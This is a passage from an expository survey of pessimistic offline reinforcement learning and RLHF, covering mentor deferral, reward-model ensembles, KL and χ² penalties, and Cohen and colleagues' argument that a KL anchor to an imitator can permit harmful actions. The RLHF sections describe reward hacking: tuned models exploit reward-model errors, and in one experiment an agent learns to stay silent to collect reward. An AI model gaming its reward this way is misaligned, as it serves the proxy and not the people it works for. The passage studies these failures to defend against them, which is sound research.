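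The finding has had the clearest effect on research that learns rewards from people's preferences, where people say which of two recorded episodes they like better, a program infers a reward from their answers, and an offline algorithm learns from that reward. Researchers had mostly tested such methods on D4RL. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent can do well there with a completely wrong reward, so a high score is weak evidence that the program inferred the preferences correctly. They therefore built new datasets from Meta-World and another simulator.

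*Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the Meta-World datasets of Choi and colleagues because, it reports, agents can't learn from them with random or constant rewards. Li and colleagues had succeeded with wrong rewards on Meta-World tasks, but they had collected and labelled their data differently. Robustness to a wrong reward therefore depends on the dataset as much as on the task or the algorithm.

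Li and colleagues propose a measure that is higher when an algorithm can do well on a dataset without using the rewards. One trains an agent with each of the three false rewards, takes the lowest true score, and divides the best achievable score by the gap between the two. If the best achievable score is 100, ATAC's results give a value of about 12 for the half-trained Hopper data and about 2 for the replay data. The value depends on the algorithm. Computing it requires running the agents, so the measure suits benchmarks better than a hospital's records.

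Robustness to a wrong reward also doesn't imply robustness to other faults. *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (2024) disturbed the commands that trained controllers sent to simulated legged robots. On HalfCheetah and Ant, offline agents matched or beat agents trained by trial and error when the disturbances were random. When the disturbances were chosen to do the most harm, the offline agents' performance fell sharply, with average reward on Ant dropping below zero. The paper attributes this to their lack of varied experience. A dataset that shows few ways of staying within familiar states protects an agent from a bad reward, but it also contains little about how to recover after being pushed out of them.

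## What does the agent do when it meets an unfamiliar state after deployment?

The agent keeps acting, because the halt state exists only in the planner's model. Deployment uses the finished policy, which picks an action in every state, including states that training never covered. Wind, an unusual patient or a change in the environment can put the agent in such a state, where it acts on values that nobody has checked.

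### An imagined halt and a real one

In the earlier example, a known action sometimes drops the agent from a room into a corridor. Suppose the corridor has two doors, one leading back to the room and the other to a pit that gives a reward of −1 at every step forever. Neither door appears in the data and neither brings an immediate reward, so MOReL's pessimistic model sends both to HALT and values both at −9, although the true value of going back to the room is at least 4.5. Pessimism made the corridor unattractive, but it gives the agent no reason to prefer either door once it is there.

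MOReL's simulated episodes end at the first unknown state-action pair, so the policy gets no practice beyond that point, and its action there would depend on how its network happens to extrapolate. The algorithm Kidambi and colleagues describe returns only a policy, so the detector of unknown pairs is not used after training.

A real halt is an action the agent takes, such as cutting a robot's motors or calling a doctor. It requires a detector that runs during deployment and a safe way to stop. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely where it is, but a car in the fast lane can't.

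A changed environment is harder to handle because the situation may still look familiar to the agent. If a hospital's supplier doubles the strength of a tablet, giving two tablets for a common infection still matches the training data, but the result estimated from that data is now wrong. A detector that compares new cases with the training data can't detect the change until patients' reactions start to look unusual.

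### How much of the loss comes from test-time states

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, give evidence that this is a large part of the problem. They trained implicit Q-learning (IQL) agents offline on six simulated tasks (two ant mazes, a kitchen and three robot-hand tasks), then continued training them online. Throughout, they measured how far each agent's actions were from a strong expert policy's on three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the agent itself visited.

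In many of the tasks, the error on the agent's own states fell while the other two stayed flat. That error was also the best predictor of the agent's returns. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as they can on the states in the dataset, and that performance often depends on how well the policy generalises beyond them.

The flat errors are weaker evidence than they look. New data come from the states that the agent visits, so they may do little to correct mistakes on recorded states, and the policy could still be wrong there. The experiment also covers one algorithm, and a policy can differ from an expert's without being worse. But the experiment shows that the agents had much to learn about the states they visited, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that pessimism had kept them safely within states the data covered.

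If someone can still choose how to collect the data, Park and colleagues recommend wide coverage rather than clean demonstrations. Adding more noise to an expert's actions made the recorded behaviour worse, but the agents trained on it generally did better. This fits the earlier robot-arm results, in which conservative Q-learning (CQL) learned more from an expert that made mistakes than from a flawless one.

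Their other remedy applies after deployment. It nudges each action in the direction that raises its estimated value:

a ← a + β · ∇ₐQ(s, a)

Here β is a step size, and the Q-network stays fixed. A second version keeps adjusting the policy's weights on the states it meets, but limits how far the policy can move from the original. Both versions improved on plain IQL in many of eight tasks, often by a wide margin. They rely on the Q-network in the states where it had the least training, so their success suggests that its value estimates were still useful a short way outside the data. Their success is only weak evidence about states far from the data.

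### Heading back to familiar ground

CQL has no preference, in an unfamiliar state, for actions that lead back to the data. PessORL, the algorithm that Li and colleagues propose in *Dealing with the Unknown*, is an attempt to create one. To CQL's loss it adds

ε · ( E_{s∼d_φ}[ V(s) ] − E_{s∼D}[ V(s) ] )

V(s) is the average Q-value of the policy's actions in state s, D is the dataset, and d_φ is a distribution that favours unfamiliar states. Minimising this term lowers values in unfamiliar states and raises them in states in D, with a strength set by ε.

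To build d_φ, the program weights each state by an ensemble's disagreement about what follows it, times exp(V(s)). Like CQL's soft maximum, this weighting pushes down mainly high values, here those of unfamiliar states. Errors in the disagreement signal therefore matter less where values are already low.

Li and colleagues prove that the learned value of every state is at or below the true value if ε is small enough relative to α, the strength of CQL's own pushes. They also prove that unfamiliar states have a lower average learned value than recorded ones if ε is large enough. These two conditions are in tension. The cap on ε is proportional to the smallest value of D_CQL in any state, so it can fall to zero if the policy copies the behaviour policy in even one state. The first result also assumes exact knowledge of rewards and transitions, which the learner lacks in unfamiliar states.

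The theorems also fall short of the goal because an agent can know that recorded states are better than unfamiliar ones without knowing which actions lead to them. The loss contains no Bellman backups from unfamiliar states, so the agent depends on the network to generalize from actions in nearby recorded states. This may work in a maze, where moving left has much the same effect everywhere, but it is less likely to work for a patient whose illnesses change what a drug does.

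Li and colleagues tested PessORL in two mazes. The dataset had about 1,000 expert routes from one starting point to one goal, and the agent then had to reach the same goal from random starting points. PessORL beat CQL, BEAR, plain imitation and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm in both mazes, over three random seeds.

On D4RL, PessORL scored higher than CQL on 22 of 24 datasets, though in many cases the gap was smaller than the variation between seeds. The largest gain was on data from a half-trained Ant agent, where PessORL scored 85, CQL 51 and plain imitation 83. On expert data for HalfCheetah, PessORL scored 71, below both CQL at 80 and imitation at 94. Li and colleagues attribute this to value estimates that are too low for unfamiliar states and actions. None of these benchmarks is designed to put the robot in an unfamiliar state, so the maze is the only direct test of whether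 the agent returns to familiar ones.

### Changing course during the episode

An agent can also use the result of a mistake to choose its next action. Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, illustrate this with a room with four doors, one of them unlocked. In each episode, a picture indicates which door will open. If the agent reads the picture correctly 70 per cent of the time, a fixed policy escapes in 70 per cent of episodes. In the rest, it pushes a locked door and the state doesn't change, so it pushes the same door again until time runs out. An agent that remembers which doors failed always gets out within four attempts.

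Making the fixed policy more pessimistic doesn't help, because it still ignores what has just happened. Ghosh and colleagues prove that on some problems, every policy that looks only at the current state does far worse, on a Bayesian average over plausible environments, than one that uses the history of the episode.

The APE-V algorithm trains several value functions and gives them equal weight at the start of an episode. After each step, it compares each function's estimate with the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, and multiplies the function's weight by exp(−error²). If two functions start with equal weight and one has no error while the other is off by 1.5, the accurate one has 90 per cent of the weight after a single step. The policy takes these weights as an input, so it can follow whichever function has been most accurate so far.

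In the locked room, APE-V often escaped even when only one of its value functions matched the picture to the right door. A pessimistic policy did badly in such cases because the mistaken functions lowered its estimate of the right door's value. APE-V also learned to try nearby doors first, which saves time when several are plausible.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. After training on 200 mazes, APE-V solved 31 per cent of maze images it had never seen, against 23 per cent for a pessimistic version. After 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79 and 75 per cent, a gap no bigger than the variation between seeds. APE-V made little difference on D4RL, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to datasets that don't leave the agent with several clearly different possibilities. They also expect no gain in situations the data don't cover. For example, a navigation agent whose data include no trips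 on side streets has no competing hypotheses about them to choose between.

Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that offline training should aim for adaptability whenever a policy will keep learning or adjusting afterwards. They want the policy to have a memory, try some uncertain actions, and be able to revise its beliefs. This would also help when the environment has changed, because the agent can infer the change from its observations. Theirs is a position paper with no experiments of its own. They concede that overestimated values return once explicit pessimism is relaxed, and that some pessimism may still be necessary. Few benchmarks measure whether a policy improves over repeated episodes, so they propose scoring agents on their total return across several episodes, in environments that may differ from the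 one that produced the data.

Adaptation after deployment is much less useful when the agent's first mistake can't be undone, such as giving a patient a fatal dose. An agent that tries a locked door loses only a few seconds, and a driver who finds a side street blocked can turn round.

### Returning from pessimism to optimism

Some agents resume full training after deployment, updating their values and policy on new experience. This is called offline-to-online reinforcement learning, and performance often drops at first. Pessimistic value estimates can cause this drop. Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 10, but the agent estimates it at 6. While exploring, the agent tries an unfamiliar action worth 8. If new data correct the estimate for the unfamiliar action first, the agent switches to that worse action until its estimate for the usual one rises above 8.

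According to *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuning disappoints because training becomes unstable when the data suddenly change and because a pessimistic policy explores too little to find anything better. Ni and colleagues similarly argue that if offline training gives an action almost no probability, that action may never come up again, so the agent never learns that it was good.

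How pessimistic an agent should be at the start depends on whether the deployment environment still matches its data. The optimism-pessimism study trained four policies for the same task, ranging from the most optimistic, which maximised the return predicted by its model, to the most pessimistic, which minimised the model's uncertainty. The most pessimistic policy did best when the online task was the same as in the data, but the most optimistic did best when the researchers changed the dynamics and rewards. The same reversal appeared in four controlled settings that varied the task and data quality.

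A single penalty weight λ commits the agent to one balance between return and certainty before anyone knows which case applies. It may also exclude useful policies. Suppose three policies score 10, 4 and 0 for return, and 0, 4 and 10 for certainty. For any weighting of the two scores, the better extreme policy averages at least 5 and the middle one averages 4, so no λ selects the middle policy. Yet neither extreme policy beats it on both scores, and it may be the right starting point.

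The study's method, HiP3, therefore treats return and certainty as separate goals during offline training, which produces the varied pool of policies. Online, it chooses policies from this pool and continues training them. HiP3 had the highest average return among the methods compared, on both unchanged and altered tasks.

The robots in these tests are simulated, so a fall does no damage. Agents that learn by trying unfamiliar actions lose the protection that pessimism offered, and the boldest policy performed best in the altered tasks partly because its failures had no lasting consequences.

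### Handing over to a mentor

The agent's remaining option is to let someone else decide. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that does this. At any step, a mentor, perhaps a person or an older policy known to be safe, can choose an action for the agent.

The agent starts with several world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment produces observations and rewards. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it goes. At every step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a number β. It judges each plan by its lowest value under any of those models, and looks for the plan where that value is highest. For example, if four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02 and β is 0.95, the agent considers the first three.

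| Plan | Value in model 1 | Value in model 2 | Value in model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cautious | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.85, the agent considers only models 1 and 2 and picks the bold plan, whose worst value under those models is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also considers model 3 and picks the cautious plan. It ignores the unlikely fourth model in both cases.

The agent decides whether to defer to the mentor by drawing one world-model and one hypothesis about the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It works out what the mentor would earn in that world and compares this with the worst-case value of its own best plan. If the mentor would earn more by over a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

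Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Take any event E, such as a particular kind of accident. Write μ for the true world and μ_E for an imaginary twin that matches it until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. The probability that the agent itself ever brings about E for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / w(μ_E)

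where w(μ_E) is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start.

Until E occurs, no observation can distinguish the twin from the true world, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If β is close enough to 1, the twin remains among the models the agent considers, and any plan that would cause E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds a better plan or calls the mentor.

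The twin works like MOReL's halt state, with two improvements. Nobody has to specify which events are dangerous, because the collection contains a twin for every event that a program can recognise within set limits on time and memory. The agent can also defer to the mentor when every plan looks as bad as the halt state. However, β may have to be extreme. If the twin starts with a probability of one in 100,000, keeping the chance of a first accident below 1 per cent requires β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period in which the mentor chooses every action would help by raising the probability of the true world before the agent takes over.

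The second main result is that, in the long run, the value of the agent's own policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Both results assume that the true environment is in the agent's collection, and the second also assumes that the mentor's policy is among the agent's hypotheses. Observed rewards must stay above some positive minimum, so that a worst-case value of zero indicates something the agent has never seen.

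The agent doesn't become a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2. However large β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, so an observer eventually becomes 99 per cent sure that it isn't flipping a fair coin. The agent gets more reward than the mentor here, but the example also shows that actions the mentor might take individually can form a pattern that the mentor would almost never produce.

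The rule against unprecedented events also applies to good ones, so the agent won't be the first to try a promising cure if that counts as a new event. Once an event has happened, the rule no longer protects against it, even if the mentor caused it by mistake.

Nobody can run this agent on a realistic problem, because updating probabilities over such a rich collection of models is intractable. Cohen and Hutter offer the design as something for practical methods to approximate. Their performance result holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to reach that performance. They point out that no such bound is possible in general when the environment has traps.

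### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

An agent may face two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to a trap with low reward forever. An optimistic agent may choose the trap, and a pessimistic one may refuse both actions. No algorithm can do well here without more information. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and solves it by having the agent ask a mentor for help.

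Plaut and colleagues also criticise the way earlier work measured success. Cohen and Hutter compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state, so an agent already in Hell does as well as the mentor would from there. Plaut and colleagues instead run the agent and the mentor separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the whole difference in reward counts against the agent.

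Their agent has no dataset and never sees its rewards. It learns only from the mentor's answers, as follows:

1. A default algorithm, which has learned to predict the mentor's choices, proposes an action.
2. The agent looks for the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that state is within a set distance, the agent takes the proposed action. If it isn't, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.

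A hospital program that proposes drugs, for example, would act alone if a doctor has already chosen the proposed drug for a very similar patient, and otherwise call a doctor. The agent also asks for help at random now and then, so that the default algorithm keeps improving.

The guarantee depends on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. An action that the mentor chose in one state must be nearly as good in a similar state, with any loss limited to a constant times the distance between the two. With some standard assumptions as well, the total reward lost and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks for help on a shrinking share of steps. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, where an agent could eventually ask about every one.

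An earlier paper from the same line of work, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), dealt with safety alone. It guarantees that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero as T grows, whereas other bounds make only the average chance per step go to zero. The difference is large. If the chance at each of a million steps is one in 1,000, which looks small, about 1,000 catastrophes should be expected over the whole run if the run could continue after each one. (Both papers measure the agent against its mentor, so a careless mentor makes for a careless agent.)

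The newer paper then proves that any algorithm with the safety guarantee also earns high reward. Such an algorithm avoids every possible catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor does. Drifting into worse states than the mentor's can be counted as a catastrophe, so the algorithm avoids that too and ends up in states about as good as the mentor's.

The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly when states have many features. With n features, the number of times it asks for help over T steps grows like T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). Ignoring constants and logarithms, it asks for help on the following shares of steps.

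| Features describing a state | After a million steps | After a billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 93% | 90% |

These are upper bounds, and an agent that meets mostly similar states would need far less help. But a patient's chart has far more than ten features, so going by this guarantee alone, a doctor might have to be present almost all the time.

The algorithm also needs to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to having a flawless detector of unfamiliar states. No such detector exists, and the ensemble disagreement that many offline methods use can miss large errors, as it did in the HalfCheetah test of MOReL's signal. If the algorithm fails to flag an unfamiliar state, the agent acts alone when it should have asked for help.

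Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting from an offline dataset could greatly reduce how many questions the agent asks its mentor, because the recorded decisions would serve as answers already given. The agent would use the record to determine where it can act alone, and a person would decide what to do elsewhere. They leave this to future work.

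## Can pessimism keep language models within what their training supports?

Tuning a language model to people's preferences is a version of the offline problem. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and these comparisons serve as the fixed record. A second network, the reward model, learns from them to give the preferred responses higher scores, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. The prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, so this is a one-step problem, like the hospital's choice between two drugs.

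As tuning goes on, the language model writes responses unlike any that people compared, and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward model's score usually keeps rising, while true quality rises for a time and then often falls. According to a statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the responses may become repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated.

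The parallel with offline reinforcement learning is only partial. A robot's planner has to predict what its actions will lead to, but a language model's next state is just the text so far plus the next word. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that only the reward is uncertain for a language model.

A bigger difference from offline reinforcement learning is that developers can collect new data. The model can write new responses, and people can rate them and retrain the reward model. The model's errors can then be corrected, and optimism is useful again. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) suggests asking people to compare the responses whose difference the existing data covers worst. New ratings cost money, though, so developers may tune a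 model for many steps against a fixed reward model, and the offline problem returns during those steps.

### A lower bound on what people prefer

Zhu and colleagues study a reward model that is linear in known features, r(y) = θ · φ(y) for a response y. The chance that a person prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))). Ordinary training picks the θ̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. The pessimistic version scores a response by a lower confidence bound:

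LCB(y) = θ̂ · (φ(y) − v) − f · √( (φ(y) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(y) − v) )

Here v is the feature vector of a reference response. The formula includes it because comparisons only give information about differences between responses. Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the n recorded comparisons, where x is the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, and f shrinks as 1/√n. Apart from the use of differences, this is the penalty that pessimistic value iteration uses in linear models.

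Their example has four responses and two features that matter. To make it concrete, suppose the features are flattery, worth −1, and a worked example, worth 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between a flattering response with a worked example and a flattering response without one. In the remaining comparison, a person chooses between a flattering response without a worked example and a response with neither feature.

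The person picks the flattery 27 per cent of the time. When that happens, the only evidence about flattery is favourable, so ordinary training raises its estimated value as far as the limits on θ allow. The table shows this case for 1,000 comparisons, assuming the estimate for the worked example is accurate and f is 2.5/√1,000.

| Response | True reward | Estimate | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
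| Flattery and worked example | −0.9 | 1.46 | 2.50 | −1.04 |
| Flattery only | −1.0 | 1.36 | 2.50 | −1.14 |
| Neither (the reference) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worked example only | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The greedy rule picks a flattering response and loses 1.0. Collecting more comparisons between the two flattering responses doesn't help, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy rule's average loss stays above 0.1 for any n. The lower-bound rule picks the best response, although nobody compared that response with any other. The best response differs from the reference only in the worked example, and the other 999 comparisons measure the worked example's value. The lower-bound rule's loss shrinks as 1/√n, which is the best possible rate when the data cover the best response.

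This method can't run directly on a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest using offline algorithms such as conservative Q-learning (CQL) instead, or adding a term that keeps the tuned model close to the original.

### The usual anchor

Most developers choose the second option. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 penalise the distance between the tuned policy π and a reference policy π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training:

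r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's own responses, measured in nats. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/λ).

The KL penalty treats a response as risky if the reference model would seldom write it, much as CQL does with rare actions. It uses no estimate of where the reward model is wrong. The two penalties grow at very different rates. The table compares them for a policy that always gives one particular response, using D_CQL, the distance from the behaviour policy that CQL penalises.

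| Reference model's probability of the response | KL penalty (nats) | D_CQL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3 | 9 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 99 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 9,999 |
| 0.0001% | 13.8 | 999,999 |

Suppose that people have rated 10,000 responses from the reference model. A response with a probability of 1 per cent appears about 100 times among them, and one with a probability of 0.01 per cent appears about once, so the typical error in its estimated reward is ten times as large. The square root of D_CQL also grows by a factor of ten, while the KL penalty only doubles. (Real reward models generalise between similar responses, so counts are only a rough guide.)

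The slow growth matters when the reward model makes a large mistake. Suppose the reference model gives a good response 99 per cent of the time and a bad one 1 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores the bad one higher by 10. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy gives the bad response 99.6 per cent of the time under the KL penalty and 6 per cent of the time under D_CQL.

Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent overfitting. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model and has a KL penalty built into its formula. With a one-line change, they replace that penalty with the χ² divergence, the same measure as D_CQL. The guarantee for the resulting method, χPO, requires the data to cover only one good policy.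 Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO required some information about the policy that wrote the recorded responses, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) removes that requirement.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) tested the χ² penalty in simulated environments with flawed rewards, applying it to the states and actions that a policy visits. The penalty often led to higher true reward than KL, and its results depended less on the chosen weight. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the theory suggests a weight of σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the flawed reward and r is that reward's correlation with the true reward under the reference policy. A correlation of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.44σ, and 0.5 gives 0.87σ. Someone tuning a language model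 would have to estimate r from human ratings.

The KL penalty can also fail when the reward model makes rare but enormous errors. Suppose the reference model writes a piece of gibberish once in a billion responses, and the tuned model writes it in 1 per cent of responses. The KL divergence is then only 0.15 nats. If the reward model overrates the gibberish by 1,000, the average score rises by 10. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion error is only about 6, and the average rises by 0.06.

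Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme errors are relatively common, some policies achieve arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the reference model. When the errors are light-tailed, weakening the penalty leads to better and better policies. The reward models they measured looked light-tailed, so the heavy-tailed result matters more for future reward sources than for the ones they tested.

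### Reward models that agree on the same mistake

The KL penalty treats all unusual responses alike, including good ones. An ensemble of reward models is more selective. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and lower a response's score when the models disagree about it, as MOReL does with learned models of the environment.

Coste and colleagues tested this with ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the comparisons, and in some tests the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

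In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. With n up to 12,500, ensembles of reward models improved quality by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, while the two pessimistic rules did not. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to remove it. Without an ensemble, the KL weight had to be 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance.

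Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using preferences from real people. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five separately pretrained models and five separate fine-tuning runs for each. All 25 were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they scored the responses of tuned language models differently, especially if their pretraining differed. Given 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining gave their highest scores to different ones more than half the time.

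This diversity helped. In a summarisation task with best-of-n sampling, the chosen summary beat the untuned model's 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with an ensemble whose members didn't. Both ensembles used the plain average of their members' scores, which usually did as well as the pessimistic rules or nearly so. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging out errors, and little from penalising disagreement.

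Some errors survived because all the models in the ensemble shared them. In the human data for a chatbot task, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After tuning against an ensemble, about half of the responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length, but models tuned for factual accuracy wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers.

The next table shows why disagreement among reward models can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose the true reward of a response is 0. In the first row, one of the five models overrates it by 5, and in the second row, all five do.

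| Scores from five reward models | Average | Minimum | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where the models can all extrapolate the same way. Ensembles of environment models had the same weakness in the HalfCheetah test.

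Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules in the table are versions of one formula, −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E averages over the reward models' scores r. A very large β gives the average score, and a very small β gives the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For the first row with β = 1, the formula gives 0.22. The variance rule gives −1, which is too pessimistic because it is lower than any model's score. The formula makes each rule's assumptions clear, but it doesn't help with the second row because it is only as good as the uncertainty estimate. The paper has no experiments.

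### Building pessimism into the reward model

In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune an ordinarily trained reward model instead of using an ensemble. The model must still fit the human comparisons while giving low scores, relative to a reference policy, to the responses that best-of-64 sampling would pick. This lowers the scores of responses that the language model could exploit, unless the comparisons support those scores. Bellman-consistent pessimism does much the same with value functions.

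They tested the method on summarisation with language models of about a billion parameters. They used another language model to judge how often the summaries were better than human-written ones. The table also gives the KL divergence from the reference policy.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

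Without the KL penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a terrible policy and the pessimistic one produced the best of the four. That policy only narrowly beat the standard combination of the ordinary reward model and the KL penalty (top left cell), so the practical gain on this task was small. But it performed well even though it was 114 nats from the reference policy. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy within about 10 nats would rule it out. Adding the KL penalty did lower the pessimistic model's result.

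The same paper includes an independent test of χPO, whose better guarantee brought no clear advantage. χPO scored 39.2 per cent on summaries, against 38.8 for DPO. At writing positive film reviews it scored 92.8, below DPO (95.0) and the pessimistic reward model (98.3). The test covered two tasks with small models, and the researchers had to reimplement χPO because its code wasn't available.

### Why an anchor to an imitator can slip

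A policy can be good even when it is far from its reference, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can also be bad despite staying close. If people would never do something terrible, a KL penalty might be expected to stop the agent from doing it too. But the reference policy is a model trained to predict people, and such a model can't rule out everything that people would never do.

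Suppose a person would never send a threatening email, but the imitator assigns that action a probability of one in 1,000 because it has too little data to rule it out. The imitator's error in training, measured as the KL divergence of the person from the imitator, is only 0.001 nats. An agent that always sends the email has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the person.

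The main theorem makes this argument for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that predicts people well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that people will maximise the agent's reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, so the second's weight relative to the first's depends only on how much longer its program is. If it needs 30 extra bits, its weight is about one billionth of the first's.

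Once the event happens, the agent can act as the second hypothesis predicts. This adds about 30 bits, or 21 nats, to the KL divergence only once, however long the agent continues afterwards. A similar construction, the imaginary twin, keeps Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent safe. A pessimist avoids the event because the worst such hypothesis might be true, whereas an optimiser with a KL limit acts on whichever hypothesis permits the actions that maximise its reward.

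More training data helps surprisingly little. It affects the bound only by making the events that haven't yet occurred more complex to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

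The researchers tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the untuned model played the student. The reward was a separate program's score for how positive the student's replies were. They had trouble setting a penalty weight, so they capped the agent's total KL divergence over a 256-token episode at 10 or 20 nats.

The agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half of the maximum reward, and short turns let the agent collect more rewards in an episode. Silence added a lot to the divergence from the untuned model in the first few turns but little after that, because the untuned model gives a high probability to continuing a pattern. The effect was no weaker in longer episodes, so the total divergence is more informative than the average per token, which can look tiny.

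With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make a behaviour certain if the reference model gives it a probability of one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would stay silent like this in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the reference model probably gives the behaviour too high a probability. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untuned teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 per cent of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89 per cent.

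The experiment shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple, undesirable pattern, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. In the theorem, the danger arises because maximising reward is simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The theorem also concerns an idealised imitator that nobody can build, and the silent teacher was unhelpful but not dangerous.

### An imitator that leaves some probability unassigned

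The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps the most probable models of the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Ask for details | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Send a threat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

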